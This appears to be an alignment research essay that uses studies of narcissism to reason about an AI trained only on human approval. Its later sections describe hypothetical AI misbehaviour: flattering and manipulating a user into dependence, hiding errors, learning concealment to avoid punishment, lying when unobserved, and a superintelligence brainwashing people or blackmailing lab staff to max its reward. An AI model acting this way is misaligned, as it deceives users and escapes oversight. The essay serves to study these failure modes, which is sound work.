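One way to find out whether people have an ability they don't use is to ask them to use it. In *Moving narcissus*, Hepper, Hart and Sedikides (2014) asked people to empathize. In their preliminary study, more narcissistic people had reported less empathy for a person in a short written story. Entitlement, exploitativeness and exhibitionism accounted for that result, so the more benign parts of narcissism, such as confidence, did not seem to be responsible.

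In the next study, participants watched a video of a woman in distress. The researchers told only some of them to take her perspective. Among narcissistic participants, those who received this instruction reported more empathy for her than those who did not. The instruction made little difference to people low in narcissism, probably because they were already taking her perspective, according to the University of Surrey's *Psychology research breakthrough suggests narcissists are capable of empathy*.

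Participants could have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear, so in a further study Hepper and colleagues measured heart rate, which tends to rise when people respond to someone else's distress and is much harder to fake. Participants high in entitlement and similar traits had a weaker heart-rate response to a five-minute recording, but the difference was smaller when participants were told to take the speaker's perspective. Hepper and colleagues conclude that narcissistic people's low empathy does not reflect an inability to empathize.

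These experiments are the best evidence that the problem is partly motivational, but they are evidence about affective empathy more than about concern. A faster heartbeat shows that the recording affected the listener, but someone upset by another person's suffering can mainly want to stop feeling upset. The British Psychological Society points out that the samples were fairly small and mostly students, that all the scenarios involved romantic relationships, and that nobody knows whether the extra empathy would lead people to help more.

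*Symptom severity and mindreading in narcissistic personality disorder* (Bilotta, Carcione and colleagues, 2018) describes a study by Marcoux and colleagues of narcissistic men who also had psychopathic traits. The men's nervous systems reacted unusually strongly to the sight of other people's pain, but the men reported no matching distress. Marcoux and colleagues took this to mean that the men could recognise suffering and were motivated to disregard it. But the men may equally have been out of touch with their own feelings, which would be a failure of ability rather than motivation.

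Some narcissistic people also seem to read others well when it benefits them. Di Giacomo, Andreini and colleagues write in *The dark side of empathy in narcissistic personality disorder* (2023) that exploitative people are better than others at recognising negative emotions, because they are looking for weaknesses to use.

### The case for incapacity

The evidence that narcissistic people *can't* empathise comes mainly from patients. In *Disturbed emotion recognition in patients with narcissistic personality disorder* (2012), Marissen and colleagues compared 20 people with NPD, 20 with anxious or avoidant personality disorders and 20 healthy people. The patients with NPD were worse than the healthy group at recognising emotions in faces. Jauk and Kanske report that these patients were also unaware of their difficulty. The finding of poorer recognition contradicts Ritter and colleagues' result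 with photographs, and both samples are too small to settle the question.

Instead of using a laboratory test, Bilotta and colleagues asked patients at an Italian clinic to recount an important event from the previous six months that involved someone else. Interviewers then scored how well each patient understood the mental states of the people in the story. The 32 patients with NPD did worse than 57 patients with no personality disorder and about as well as 157 patients with other personality disorders. An interview can reveal mistakes that would not show up in a test using photographs. For example, someone may recognise that Joe is angry but wrongly assume that the anger is directed at them, when Joe has just had a bad day.

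The interview concerns real life, but a poor score can reflect a lack of habit, a lack of ability, or both. A patient who can't explain why his sister was upset in March may be unable to work it out, or may never have thought about it. Showing people a photograph with four options amounts to instructing them to think about someone's feelings, much as Hepper and colleagues did. People who rarely consider others could therefore do well with the photograph and badly in the interview, which is roughly what Ritter's and Bilotta's patients did. The results from Marissen's patients are harder to explain this way, because they had instructions too and still made more mistakes.

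Brain imaging offers some evidence on this question but may not settle it. Jauk and Kanske explain that sharing another person's feelings and working out their thoughts depend on different brain networks, so one could be impaired without the other. The anterior insula, a region deep in the side of the brain, is active both when people feel pain or disgust and when they see someone else feeling it. A team at the Charité hospital in Berlin found less grey matter in the insula region in patients with NPD than in healthy people. DocCheck, a German medical news site, quotes the psychiatrist Stefan Röpke as saying that the volume of grey matter there correlated with empathy. The hospital's press release, Charité (2013), describes these patients as good at recognising what others feel but showing little compassion.

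The physical difference seen in the scans does not establish that people with narcissistic personality lack the capacity for empathy. A smaller insula could cause low empathy, or a lifetime of paying little attention to other people's feelings could affect the insula. Scanning each person once can't show which came first.

Scans of brain activity are no clearer. Di Giacomo and colleagues describe a study by Fan and colleagues in which participants without a diagnosis tried to empathise with pictures of faces. In people high in narcissism, activity in the right anterior insula fell less than usual when the face showed no emotion. If the region were simply too weak, it would be unlikely to be more active than normal when there was no emotion to empathise with. Di Giacomo and colleagues connect such results with a network that switches attention between oneself and the outside world. If they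 are right, the problem involves attention as much as feeling.

Only six of the 34 neuroscience studies in Jauk and Kanske's review involved patients with NPD, who are hard to find and recruit. Small samples have already misled researchers in this field once. *Automatic imitation is reduced in narcissists but only in egocentric perspective-takers* (Bukowski and Samson, 2021) describes a study of about two dozen people, which found that narcissistic people are less prone to copy others' finger movements unintentionally. Some researchers regard such copying as a building block of empathy. Later studies with 57, 203 and 201 participants did not find the reduction, and Bukowski and Samson's own study of 100 people found it only among those who were especially self-centred in a separate task.

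Di Giacomo and colleagues favour a compromise, in which patients with NPD have a real deficit in affective empathy but are unmotivated to use their cognitive empathy. This fits Ritter's patients well but Hepper's participants less well, because taking someone's perspective changed their feelings and heart rate. Motivation must account for at least part of the affective shortfall in people like them, but whether it does so in patients is unknown. The experiments supporting disuse are stronger, but they did not test diagnosed patients, as the research supporting incapacity did. Giving diagnosed patients Hepper's instructions and observing whether they then help anyone would be a more useful test than another questionnaire.

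### A missing part or an idle one

The two explanations have different implications for designing an AGI's reward function. If narcissistic people lack a component that makes others' feelings matter to them, a designer who wrote only Approval Reward would omit the same component. The designer would need to add it, either as Sympathy Reward or as something better aimed at welfare. Asking the finished agent to consider its users' feelings would not help, and might make it better at predicting what pleases them.

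If people with narcissistic personality have empathy but seldom use it, adding empathy to the AGI would not be enough. The designer would also have to decide what triggers it and make sure that other motives don't suppress it. Hepper and colleagues triggered it by asking participants to take another person's perspective. Nobody asks Felix to do this, and his client's excitement about the restaurant gives him a reason not to dwell on her retirement. An agent with Sympathy Reward might likewise learn to ignore a user's suffering, especially if her approval is easy to get.

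The explanations also call for different tests. An agent with an idle component could do well whenever an evaluator asked how a plan would affect the user, because the question would direct its attention to her. To find out what the agent does unprompted, the evaluator would have to omit the question and have a cheerful user ask for help with a plan that will hurt her.

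## When does admiration-seeking look like kindness?

People who want admiration have good reason to be pleasant, especially to strangers, whose admiration they don't have yet. Strangers can easily mistake this for kindness. Psychologists have studied how long the impression lasts by having people meet repeatedly. They have also studied, separately, whether narcissistic people help others and what they want in return.

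### First impressions

In *Why are narcissists so charming at first sight?*, Back, Schmukle and Egloff (2010) studied 73 first-year psychology students. Each student gave a brief self-introduction and judged all the others, for a total of 2,628 pairs. The more narcissistic students were more popular at first sight. The most attractive part of their narcissism was exploitativeness and entitlement, the part that causes the most trouble in the long run.

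Scientific American's *Why Do Narcissists Lose Popularity Over Time?* reports that students liked flashy, neat clothes, a self-assured manner, charming glances and witty remarks in their peers. All four were most closely linked to exploitativeness and entitlement. Students high in those two traits were also the most likely to dislike everyone else, so their charming glances were weaker evidence than usual that they liked someone.

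People may mistake narcissism for self-esteem. Giacomin and Jordan (2018), in *Misperceiving grandiose narcissism as self-esteem*, found that observers rated narcissistic people higher in self-esteem than others whose self-esteem was equally high, and liked them more because of it. When the researchers drew attention to the narcissism, the extra liking disappeared.

### How the charm wears off

The psychologist Delroy Paulhus had groups of strangers meet for a 20-minute discussion every week for seven weeks. Each group had five people, according to Paulhus Lab's *Self-Enhancement*. After the first week, group members saw the more narcissistic people as confident, entertaining and intelligent. By the last week, they saw them as arrogant, boastful and hostile.

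Leckelt and colleagues looked for the cause in *Behavioral processes underlying the decline of narcissists' popularity over time* (2015), which followed 311 students for three weeks. The students introduced themselves, later worked in teams, and finally played a game in which they discussed one another's personalities. The link between narcissism and popularity became more and more negative. According to Scientific American, expressive and dominant behaviour makes people more popular, while arrogant and combative behaviour makes them less so. The narcissistic students were mostly expressive and dominant at first, then moved towards arrogance and combativeness, or from admiration to rivalry in the model described earlier. By the end, their peers considered them untrustworthy.

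Time may not be the whole explanation, because the tasks changed too. Discussing someone's personality gives others a chance to contradict them that a self-introduction does not.

People high in narcissistic admiration can begin to make a bad impression within about an hour. Bush-Evans, Hart and colleagues (2025), in *Narcissism in Action*, put 101 people into 23 teams and gave each team a five-minute icebreaker, then 60 minutes to get out of an escape room. Teammates rated one another after the icebreaker and again after the game. They rated people high in admiration as confident both times, but also as somewhat arrogant after only five minutes (a correlation of .28). After the game, they also rated them as less empathic (−.36). Teammates did not reliably agree on who was empathic until they had worked together, so a short, friendly conversation seems to reveal little about a person's empathy.

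Bush-Evans and colleagues write that people high in admiration also struck others as likeable, but the results they describe do not show this. These people considered themselves likeable and, after the game, overestimated how likeable others found them. The study was also a poor test of early charm, because after the icebreaker teammates did not reliably agree on who was likeable, and nearly half the teams included people who already knew each other.

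Narcissistic people seem to lose their early social advantage, but they don't always end up disliked. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes a study by Anna Czarna and colleagues in which narcissistic students made great first impressions, but their popularity had levelled off three months later. Emotionally intelligent students started with fewer friends and ended with more. Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues pooled studies of self-enhancement, the habit of seeing oneself too favourably, which is common in narcissism. They found that others valued self-enhancers more on first meeting but not after long acquaintance.

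Most of these studies measured popularity, which is a poor measure of kindness because Felix is trying to be popular. But Bush-Evans and colleagues also measured how teams fared. Teams with more rivalry felt less united, and teams that felt less united performed worse. Admiration made no detectable difference, though with 23 teams the study could have detected only a large effect.

Narcissistic people also seem to lose popularity through arrogance and hostility, which an agent that learned only to win approval would avoid. Its charm might therefore last much longer than a narcissistic person's. Felix's clients, for example, have no reason to stop liking him until the restaurant fails. Long acquaintance alone would not reveal that the agent was seeking approval.

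Narcissistic people may deal with their fading charm by finding new people. Erika Carlson and colleagues found that narcissistic people know they make good first impressions that later deteriorate, according to Scientific American. W. Keith Campbell and Stacy Campbell argue that narcissistic people keep returning to the early stage of relationships, when they get the most positive feedback and the drawbacks have not yet appeared.

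### Helping with and without an audience

In the summer of 2014, millions of people filmed themselves pouring ice water over their heads for the ALS Association, a charity for people with a fatal nerve disease. Anyone whose friend challenged them to the "ice bucket challenge" was supposed to either take the soaking or give $100. People could therefore respond with a public video, a fairly private donation, or both.

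In *The Strategic Helper*, Konrath, Ho and Zarins (2016) asked 9,062 adults what they had done. They measured narcissism with a single question, asking people how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 7, that they were narcissists. People answer this candidly enough for their scores to correlate with those from longer questionnaires. Of the 2,198 people whom someone had challenged, more than half did nothing.

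| **Response to the challenge** | **People** | **Average narcissism** |
|---|---|---|
| **Donated only** | 237 | 2.68 |
| **Did nothing** | 1,288 | 2.98 |
| **Donated and posted a video** | 337 | 2.99 |
| **Posted a video only** | 336 | 3.14 |

People who only donated were the least narcissistic, and people who only posted a video were the most. The gap is not large. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who posted would be more narcissistic about 58% of the time.

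Konrath and colleagues suspect that narcissistic people wanted the attention. But a video cost nothing and the donation cost $100, so the people who posted may have been saving money. Comparing the two groups of donors avoids this problem, because both gave. Donors who also posted a video were more narcissistic than those who gave quietly (2.99 against 2.68), which is better evidence that the audience mattered. Even so, people who like being on camera may differ in other ways, such as being more outgoing, and all the participants reported their own behaviour.

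The study also gives no sign that narcissistic people refuse to help, since people who donated and posted were about as narcissistic as people who did nothing. Narcissism seems unrelated to whether someone volunteers, perhaps because people volunteer for so many reasons. Konrath and colleagues describe Brunell and colleagues' survey of active volunteers, in which the more narcissistic ones gave more weight to social concerns, advancing their careers and escaping their own problems. In another survey, by Eberly-Lewis and Coetzee, narcissistic people said they helped more in public and when they could get something back, such as a returned favour or a line on a résumé. Empathic people reported less of both, a difference that a charity might miss if it counted only hours worked.

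These findings fit a theory by Campbell and Foster, which Konrath and colleagues use to make their predictions. According to the theory, narcissism makes status and power more rewarding and warmth less rewarding, so narcissistic people help others as a means to another end. The theory is harder to reconcile with the blunted neural response to social reward that Zhou and colleagues found.

According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Fundraiser's Guide to Getting Narcissists to Give*, a follow-up survey by Konrath found that narcissistic people were more willing to give their time when they got public recognition or something in return. They were also more willing when the appeal was highly emotional or signalled distress, which admiration-seeking explains less well. Konrath speculates that they are alert to other people's vulnerabilities and like to play the hero. But some of their helping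 would be kinder than it looks if strong distress moves people who rarely think about others' feelings, as perhaps it does, much as an instruction to take someone's perspective did in Hepper and colleagues' experiments.

### People who believe they are exceptionally kind

Most people high in grandiose narcissism don't claim to be especially kind. They rate themselves highly on intelligence and status, but only about average on intimacy and getting on with others. Konrath and colleagues note that such people care no more than others, and perhaps less, about giving socially desirable answers on questionnaires. People high in this trait seem to want attention more than a reputation for goodness.

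*Communal Narcissism* (Gebauer et al., 2012) describes people who want to be great at kindness. Communal narcissists have the same grandiosity and entitlement as other narcissists but base them on being caring. The questionnaire for the trait includes the statement "I am the most helpful person I know."

*Agentic Narcissism, Communal Narcissism, and Prosociality* (Nehrlich et al., 2019) compared people's opinions of their own helpfulness with their behaviour in one study and with other people's ratings of them in another. Communal narcissists thought themselves very helpful, but neither their behaviour nor the ratings supported this.

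In contrast, Dufner and colleagues found in a meta-analysis that people who overrated their own warmth and helpfulness tended to strike others as warm and helpful. The two findings may be compatible, because someone can slightly overrate their own kindness without believing they are the most helpful person they know. Some mild overraters may really be kind, while others may only have convinced their acquaintances that they are, and ratings can't distinguish these cases. Felix's clients, for example, would give him excellent references. Nehrlich's measure of behaviour therefore deserves more weight than anyone's opinion, although behaviour in a study is usually a small, one-off act by someone who knows that researchers are interested in it.

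People can seek admiration for kindness without lying. Communal narcissists, for example, appear to believe what they claim, so asking them about their motives would produce a sincere but useless answer.

### Do narcissistic people flatter?

Felix won his client's approval by admiring her nerve. There is little evidence that narcissistic people seek approval in this way.

The admiration and rivalry model gives little reason to expect flattery from narcissists, because neither strategy involves praising other people. Someone who wants to be superior to his colleagues has a reason not to praise them, but he might still flatter people he doesn't compete with, such as his boss or a customer.

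Workplace surveys of influence tactics offer some support. Jonason, Slomski and Partyka (2012), in *The Dark Triad at Work*, found that narcissism was associated with "soft" tactics and psychopathy with "hard" ones such as threats. Soft tactics include charm and offers of a favour as well as compliments, so a high score does not show that someone flatters. The employees also described their own behaviour, and a person who compliments the boss may want a promotion more than the boss's good opinion.

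Clinicians describe something closer to Felix. *Narcissistic Personality Disorder* discusses a hidden, "eager to please" form of narcissism, in which patients draw attention to other people and away from themselves. They often claim to function best as "the second person". Their self-esteem rises because they attribute the other person's greatness to their own contribution. For example, a man might spend a dinner party telling everyone how brilliant his wife is, barely mention himself, and go home delighted because he regards her career as his doing.

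Schalkwijk and colleagues give a second reason why a narcissistic person might praise someone extravagantly. Calling someone a genius implies that the speaker is qualified to judge, and being close to a genius is flattering too. They warn therapists that therapist and patient can come to admire each other as "the best ever, together", and both enjoy the sessions while the treatment makes no progress.

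They consider the eager-to-please form well documented in psychoanalytic writing and often missed in practice, but they give no figures for how common it is. A disorder whose main symptom is being nice to people must be easy to see in people who don't have it, since many people are eager to please because they are anxious or because they like others. Di Giacomo and colleagues say that people with NPD elicit admiration in a manipulative way, but not how often they do it through compliments.

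Narcissistic people are therefore better evidence that a wish for admiration produces charm than that it produces flattery.

### Wanting to help and wanting to look helpful

Some of the best experiments on motives for helping come from a long dispute about whether ordinary people ever help for another person's sake, though they didn't measure narcissism. Batson had found that people who feel empathic concern for someone help more. Sceptics replied that such people might help only because they feared what others would think of them if they refused.

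Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986) tested this in *Social Evaluation and the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis*. Participants read notes from a lonely young woman and could then offer to spend time with her. For some, the researchers ensured that nobody, including the woman, would know if they declined. Participants who felt more empathy still offered more help.

This rules out fear of other people's disapproval as the main reason empathic people help, but not fear of their own. Someone who turned down a lonely stranger in complete secrecy might still feel bad about it, and might help to avoid that feeling.

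In later experiments, Batson and colleagues led participants to expect that they could spare another person some electric shocks. Some participants then learned that there would be no shocks after all. Those high in empathy were as pleased by this as by having prevented the shocks themselves. Anyone who wanted the credit, even only in their own eyes, should have been disappointed.

In Batson's coin-flip studies, which began with *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), each participant assigned one task to themselves and another to a second participant, who did not exist. One task earned raffle tickets, and the other was dull and earned nothing. Participants decided alone, and the researchers told them the other person would think the tasks had been assigned by chance. Most participants gave themselves the task with raffle tickets, though hardly any thought this was the most moral choice.

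The researchers then gave participants a coin and mentioned that most people consider it fairest to give both an equal chance, for example by flipping a coin. About half flipped it. A fair coin would have given about half of them the good task, but 85 to 90 percent ended up with it, about the same proportion as among those who didn't flip. The flippers still thought they had acted more morally.

Participants may not have decided beforehand what each side of the coin meant. But when Batson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, labelled the sides, participants still favoured themselves. This bias disappeared when they faced a mirror, which tends to make people compare their behaviour with their standards. About half of those who flipped the coin in front of the mirror gave the other person the good task.

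The results rule out the idea that people flip a coin only because they want a fair outcome. The flippers probably weren't mainly trying to impress others either, since nobody saw the coin land. Batson's explanation is that they wanted to appear moral to themselves while giving up as little as possible. Some may instead have meant to be fair and given in when the coin went against them. Either way, they flipped the coin in private, which from the outside looks like good evidence of integrity.

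An agent that found imagined approval rewarding, as Byrnes's Approval Reward allows, might well behave kindly even when alone. This limits what anyone can learn from watching people who think they are unobserved.

### Telling the motives apart

The examples of the lonely woman and the coin don't involve the same kind of conflict as the restaurant example. Spending time with the woman would both help and please her, and the coin example involves a choice between fairness and self-interest.

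The table shows the expected behavior of three advisers, each with only one motive. The nine predictions follow from the motives, and no experiment has tested all of them.

| **What the adviser wants** | **Nobody will know whether he helped** | **Good advice would upset the client** | **The results arrive years later** |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For her to do well** | Helps anyway | Gives the advice | Wants to know how she is |
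| **For her to approve of him** | Has no reason to help | Keeps quiet | Wants to know whether she blames him |
| **To think of himself as helpful** | Does enough to feel helpful | Tells himself that silence is kinder | Decides it was the economy |

Removing the audience helps tell the first adviser from the second but, as the coin flips suggest, may not help tell the first from the third. Waiting for results can expose both the second and the third, since the client's savings will be gone whatever either adviser thinks of himself. But waiting is slow, and one bad result proves little because restaurants also fail when the adviser is honest. It takes many clients to show a pattern, and by then some will have moved on or forgotten who advised them.

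Testing someone with a conflict between pleasing and helping gives a quicker answer, but it can be unfair to people with mixed motives. If Felix cares about his client but is more afraid of upsetting her, he would keep quiet about the restaurant, just as he would if he didn't care at all. Letting him warn her anonymously would distinguish the two cases. An unsigned letter wouldn't change her opinion of him, so if he wants only her approval, he has no reason to write it.

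## What would an agent rewarded only for approval learn to do?

Real advisers have several motives at once, but a programmer writing a reward function could include as few as one. A simple version with two would be:

R = a × approval + w × welfare

R is the reward for an action. Approval is how pleased the user is with the agent, and welfare is how much better or worse her life goes as a result of the action. The programmer chooses their weights, a and w. Setting w to 0 gives an agent rewarded only for approval. We can start by assuming that this agent takes whichever action has the highest R, although an agent may not come to want exactly what its reward function scores.

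Welfare is harder to include than it looks in the formula, because no instrument measures it and Sympathy Reward responds only to how people seem to feel.

### A failing business plan

Ines asks the agent about her plan to open a board-game café. The agent can tell that the plan will fail. It could explain the problems tactfully, or it could call the plan brilliant. It could also manipulate her for several weeks, until she stops asking her friends for advice and believes that only the agent understands her. The approval and welfare scores in the table are invented. The last three columns give the reward for different values of w, with a fixed at 1.

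| | **Approval** | **Welfare** | **Reward if w = 0** | **Reward if w = 0.5** | **Reward if w = 1** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tactful correction** | 6 | +6 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| **Flattery** | 9 | −5 | 9 | 6.5 | 4 |
| **Manipulation into dependence** | 20 | −15 | 20 | 12.5 | 5 |

With w = 0, the agent never corrects Ines. It manipulates her if it can and otherwise flatters her. Her welfare doesn't affect its choice, so it would do the same even if she were going to lose her house because of the café.

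Giving welfare some weight changes this. If the agent doesn't know how to manipulate her, it will prefer correction to flattery when

6a + 6w > 9a − 5w

which simplifies to w/a > 3/11, or about 0.27. Once it can manipulate her, correction has to beat manipulation as well:

6a + 6w > 20a − 15w

This requires w/a > 2/3.

An agent with w/a between 0.27 and 0.67 would be hard to test. At 0.5, for example, it gives Ines honest advice until it is able to manipulate her, then starts manipulating her. It never goes through a stage of flattery that might have warned someone. The programmer hasn't changed the reward function, and anyone who tested the less capable version would have seen an agent willing to say unwelcome things.

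The weight on welfare must also rise as the agent gets better at manipulation. If manipulation could win 100 points of approval for the same harm, w/a would have to exceed 94/21, or about 4.5. No fixed ratio is safe against an agent that keeps finding ways to win more approval, unless the harm to welfare grows in proportion.

### Punishing manipulation

The programmer might instead leave w at 0 and rely on Ines to object. Suppose she scores the agent at −20 if she discovers the manipulation, and call the chance of discovery p. The agent can then expect

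20(1 − p) − 20p = 20 − 40p

from manipulating her. This falls below the 9 it would get for flattery once p exceeds 11/40, or 27.5%. But then the agent flatters her, because correction still scores only 6. Even certain discovery of manipulation would not make it honest. For that, flattery would have to carry a risk too. If Ines scored the agent at 0 whenever she realised it had flattered her, she would have to realise this more than a third of the time.

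The agent can also affect p, the chance of discovery. At 30%, manipulation is worth 8 and the agent prefers flattery. If it can cut the chance to 20% by hiding the evidence, manipulation is worth 12, so the penalty gives it a reason to learn concealment.

*“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, as a user's rating does. Under such a function, punishing an agent for lying is the same as punishing it for getting caught lying, so Byrnes expects the agent to learn to avoid getting caught. He compares the agent to a prisoner whom the guards have punished for several failed escapes. If a riot left the front gate open and a bus waiting outside, nobody would expect him to stay in his cell, because the punishments taught him which attempts fail but didn't stop him from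 wanting to leave.

### Helping and flattering

The easiest way to please someone is often to help them. Byrnes thinks that when credit-seeking works well, it amounts to a desire to help. If Ines asks the agent to translate a lease and plans to go through the translation with a bilingual friend that afternoon, a good translation will please her more than a bad one with compliments.

Politicians seeking votes face similar incentives. In *Political Machinations*, Chipman (2016) describes a model by Ken Shotts, Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Herron in which a politician must choose between a policy that voters like and one that would be better for them. Early in a term, the better policy can be the better way to win votes, because voters have time to see it work. Close to the election, they probably won't see the results before they vote, so the politician gains more votes by pandering. An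 approval-driven agent should likewise be most helpful when the user sees the results before rating it.

An agent rewarded only for approval may learn that agreeing with its evaluator is sometimes the safer choice. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the supervisor's own judgement determines how well they have done. A firm may do better without performance pay, because paying workers for good evaluations makes them less honest. The equivalent for an AI would be to train it less hard on approval, though it would also learn less.

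This can happen even when raters aren't vain. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005), news outlets slant their reports towards what customers already believe, because customers take agreement as a sign of quality. Similarly, suppose Ines thinks her café has an 80% chance of success. She considers the agent equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. If it predicts success, she should raise her estimate that it is an expert from 50% to 60%. If it predicts failure, she should lower it to 34%. Although she is reasoning correctly from her beliefs, she would think less of an agent for predicting failure even if it knew more than she did.

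In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, news outlets slant their reports less when customers get independent evidence of the truth. They argue that competition between separately owned outlets can also reduce slant. Ines's friends could give her independent evidence and competing opinions, so an approval-driven agent has a reason to discourage her from asking them.

The example may exaggerate how much people dislike disagreement. Chipman describes an experiment by David Broockman and Daniel Butler, in which eight state legislators wrote to voters about their positions on issues such as the minimum wage. Voters did not think less of legislators whose positions they opposed, and many moved towards the legislator's view. But some of them may not have cared much about the issue, while Ines cares a great deal about her café.

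Tact could also narrow the gap between 6 and 9. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve users' well-being, warns that rewarding affirmation teaches models to confuse emotional support with endorsement. Someone can reassure Ines that she isn't foolish for wanting a café without telling her that this one will work. An agent that learned to do this well might get 8 for a correction, but with w = 0 it would still choose the response that gets 9.

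### Hiding bad news and taking credit

Byrnes thinks that when blame-avoidance goes wrong, people pretend not to know about problems, sugar-coat things and lie. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example of an AI assistant that installs software. The installation fails, and the assistant can redirect the error message so the user never sees it. When no error appears, she can't tell whether the assistant left her system untouched or hid a failure. If she gives it the benefit of the doubt, she will rate the hidden failure above the visible one, and training on her ratings will teach the assistant to hide errors.

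Lang and colleagues prove a general result about such cases. They assume that the rater wants the right thing but sees only part of what happened, and that the same events always look the same to her. Training then favours whatever looks best to her. If what looks best isn't actually best, the agent will make its performance look better than it is, give up something of real value to make a good impression, or both. They call the second behaviour "overjustification". For example, an assistant might clutter its output with a long log of everything it did, when a short one would serve the user better.

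An agent can hide bad news without saying anything false. Chipman reports a 2007 experiment in which constituents wrote to US senators for and against immigration reform. Senators were open with both sides about how they had voted, but told supporters of reform about one set of amendments and opponents about another. Their letters won support from people who disagreed with them and led some to think the senator had taken the opposite position. An agent could similarly hide bad news from Ines by telling her only that board games are popular and that the street is busy on Saturdays, both of which are true.

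The agent could also be too gloomy. Neil Malhotra and Yotam Margalit found that voters punish politicians whose optimistic forecasts turn out wrong, even when the politicians had no control over the outcome. Malhotra advises against setting high expectations. If Ines had a *good* plan and would rate the agent only after the opening, the agent might warn her that the first year would be terrible, and she might then thank it when the year went better than that.

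Credit-seeking distorts which problems the agent works on. With w = 0, it gains nothing from help that nobody notices. It gets no approval for fixing a dripping pipe overnight, so it would do much better to wait until Ines finds the puddle. It would also have reason to claim credit for others' work or for plain luck.

### Choosing the audience and changing it

Byrnes gives two reasons why powerful people end up surrounded by flunkies. Powerful people can choose their company, and flattering company feels better. Their subordinates also want approval, especially from someone important, so even frank people become more agreeable around them. Byrnes considers himself frank, but says he felt an unusually strong pull to please famous people he admired on the few occasions he talked to them.

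An agent that could choose its users would face the first temptation. If it served two people, one who rated everything 9 and one who rated the same work 5, it could raise its average from 7 to 9 without doing anything better. It would only have to be slow and confusing whenever the second person wrote, until she gave up. A reward for total approval would remove this incentive, since a rating of 5 still adds to the total, but the agent would still put its effort where approval was easiest to get. The other half of Byrnes's explanation applies to the users. If people came to depend on a powerful AGI for their income or safety, many would praise it whatever they thought. Whether the praise counted as approval would depend on whether the reward function responded to what people said or to how they felt.

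If the agent can't find people who approve of it, it can try to change the people it has. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) analyses this with the example of a program that chooses social media posts to get clicks. The program gains by changing users' opinions if its posts affect those opinions and the changed opinions affect its score. More emotional users may be easier to predict, so making people emotional could raise clicks. Designers can do little about the first condition, but they can remove the second by scoring each post on how many clicks a model of the user's original opinions predicts it would get.

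The same change would help Ines. If the reward depended on how she would have judged the agent's conduct before it began influencing her, the agent would get no credit for the dependence it had created. This works only if the model of the earlier Ines is accurate and the agent can't raise its score by influencing something closely related to her opinions.

Holding people to their earlier opinions also has a drawback. A good teacher changes what her pupils admire, and many are glad of it later. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that most earlier work tried to remove every incentive to influence people, and addresses the harder problem of what to optimise when some changes may be legitimate. If Ines came to value candour after a year of honest advice, a score based on her old opinions would count that year against the agent.

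### Is seeming honest easier to learn than honesty?

Byrnes considers an AGI that learns by winning the approval of a supervisor, Hugh, who values honesty. He thinks the AGI will learn "coming across as honest" more easily than honesty itself. How the agent comes across immediately affects Hugh's reaction, so a system that learns to predict his reactions will pick it up naturally. Pleasing Hugh also tracks his approval more closely than honesty does, because some of what wins his approval is dishonest. Byrnes expects the AGI to have something like an ordinary drive for status and to be "happy to lie, cheat, and steal to gain approval".

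The argument depends on how often Hugh is wrong. If he sometimes believes lies and doubts true statements, then "Hugh thinks I'm honest" predicts approval better than "I'm honest", and the agent should learn the better predictor. If he were never wrong, the two would predict approval equally well, and the argument would give no reason to expect the agent to learn one rather than the other. Nobody could tell which one it had learned until it met someone easier to fool.

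An agent rewarded only for approval may learn to lie when it can get away with it, even though honesty is simpler because it doesn't require keeping track of what Hugh knows. Byrnes answers a similar objection by pointing to game-playing programs, which can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost turns blue. If such a program can learn an exception that improves its score, a future AGI can surely learn that breaking rules is fine when nobody will notice. This argument is persuasive if the exception comes up often, but an agent that got away with only one lie in 10,000 would have much less to learn from.

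A commenter on *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* objects that overseers only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, not perfect, and that AI assistants could help. Byrnes accepts that assistants might keep an agent from going very far wrong, but replies that his claim is about what it would *want* to do if it were sure of getting away with it. He compares it to a child who gets a thrill from climbing trees and then wants to go to outer space. Keeping him out of space is easy, but to stop him wanting to go, you would have had to keep him off every tree. The analogy illustrates well how a small reward could grow into a large ambition, but it doesn't establish that this will happen, since many children climb trees without developing such an ambition.

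The agent might instead learn honest ways of winning approval first and dishonest ones later. Its programmers could then stop adjusting its motives before it finds the dishonest ones. Byrnes doubts that sincere goodness would come first, because he thinks appearing good is easier to learn.

Seeming honest may also require some disagreement. Steven Callander's model of elections, which Chipman describes, includes candidates who will say anything to win. Voters know this and distrust someone who agrees with them about everything, so a candidate can gain by taking an unpopular position. An approval-driven agent might tell Ines that her logo is ugly to make its praise for the business plan more convincing. A few unwelcome remarks are therefore weak evidence of honesty unless the agent had more approval to lose than to gain by making them.

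### Would a superintelligence remake its admirers?

Byrnes takes the argument furthest in a written debate between a pessimist and an optimist, who both represent his own thoughts. The pessimist imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that wants people to admire it. It would brainwash them into adoring fans, then modify their brains so that they could feel far more adulation than humans can now. The optimist replies that Approval Reward also produces pride in one's own virtues, which doesn't depend on manipulating anyone. But in his own voice, Byrnes similarly expects that an AGI that ruthlessly pursues people's long-term pleasure in its answers would try to take over the world and brainwash people, or fail in some stranger way.

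The worked example points in the same direction. Manipulation already scores highest when w = 0, and rebuilding people's brains is a form of manipulation that wins much more approval. But the conclusion requires three conditions besides a reward for approval. The agent must have the power to change people, the approval of the changed people must count for as much as the approval of the people they used to be, and the agent must want approval *from people*. An agent that only wanted a high score would not need admirers and might do better to seize control of the scoring. Byrnes mentions blackmailing laboratory staff into setting the reward to its maximum.

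The prediction about adoring fans depends above all on the agent choosing its actions for the approval they will bring in the future. It doesn't apply to the approval-directed agent in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, which would reject a plan to brainwash people, because they object to the plan now.

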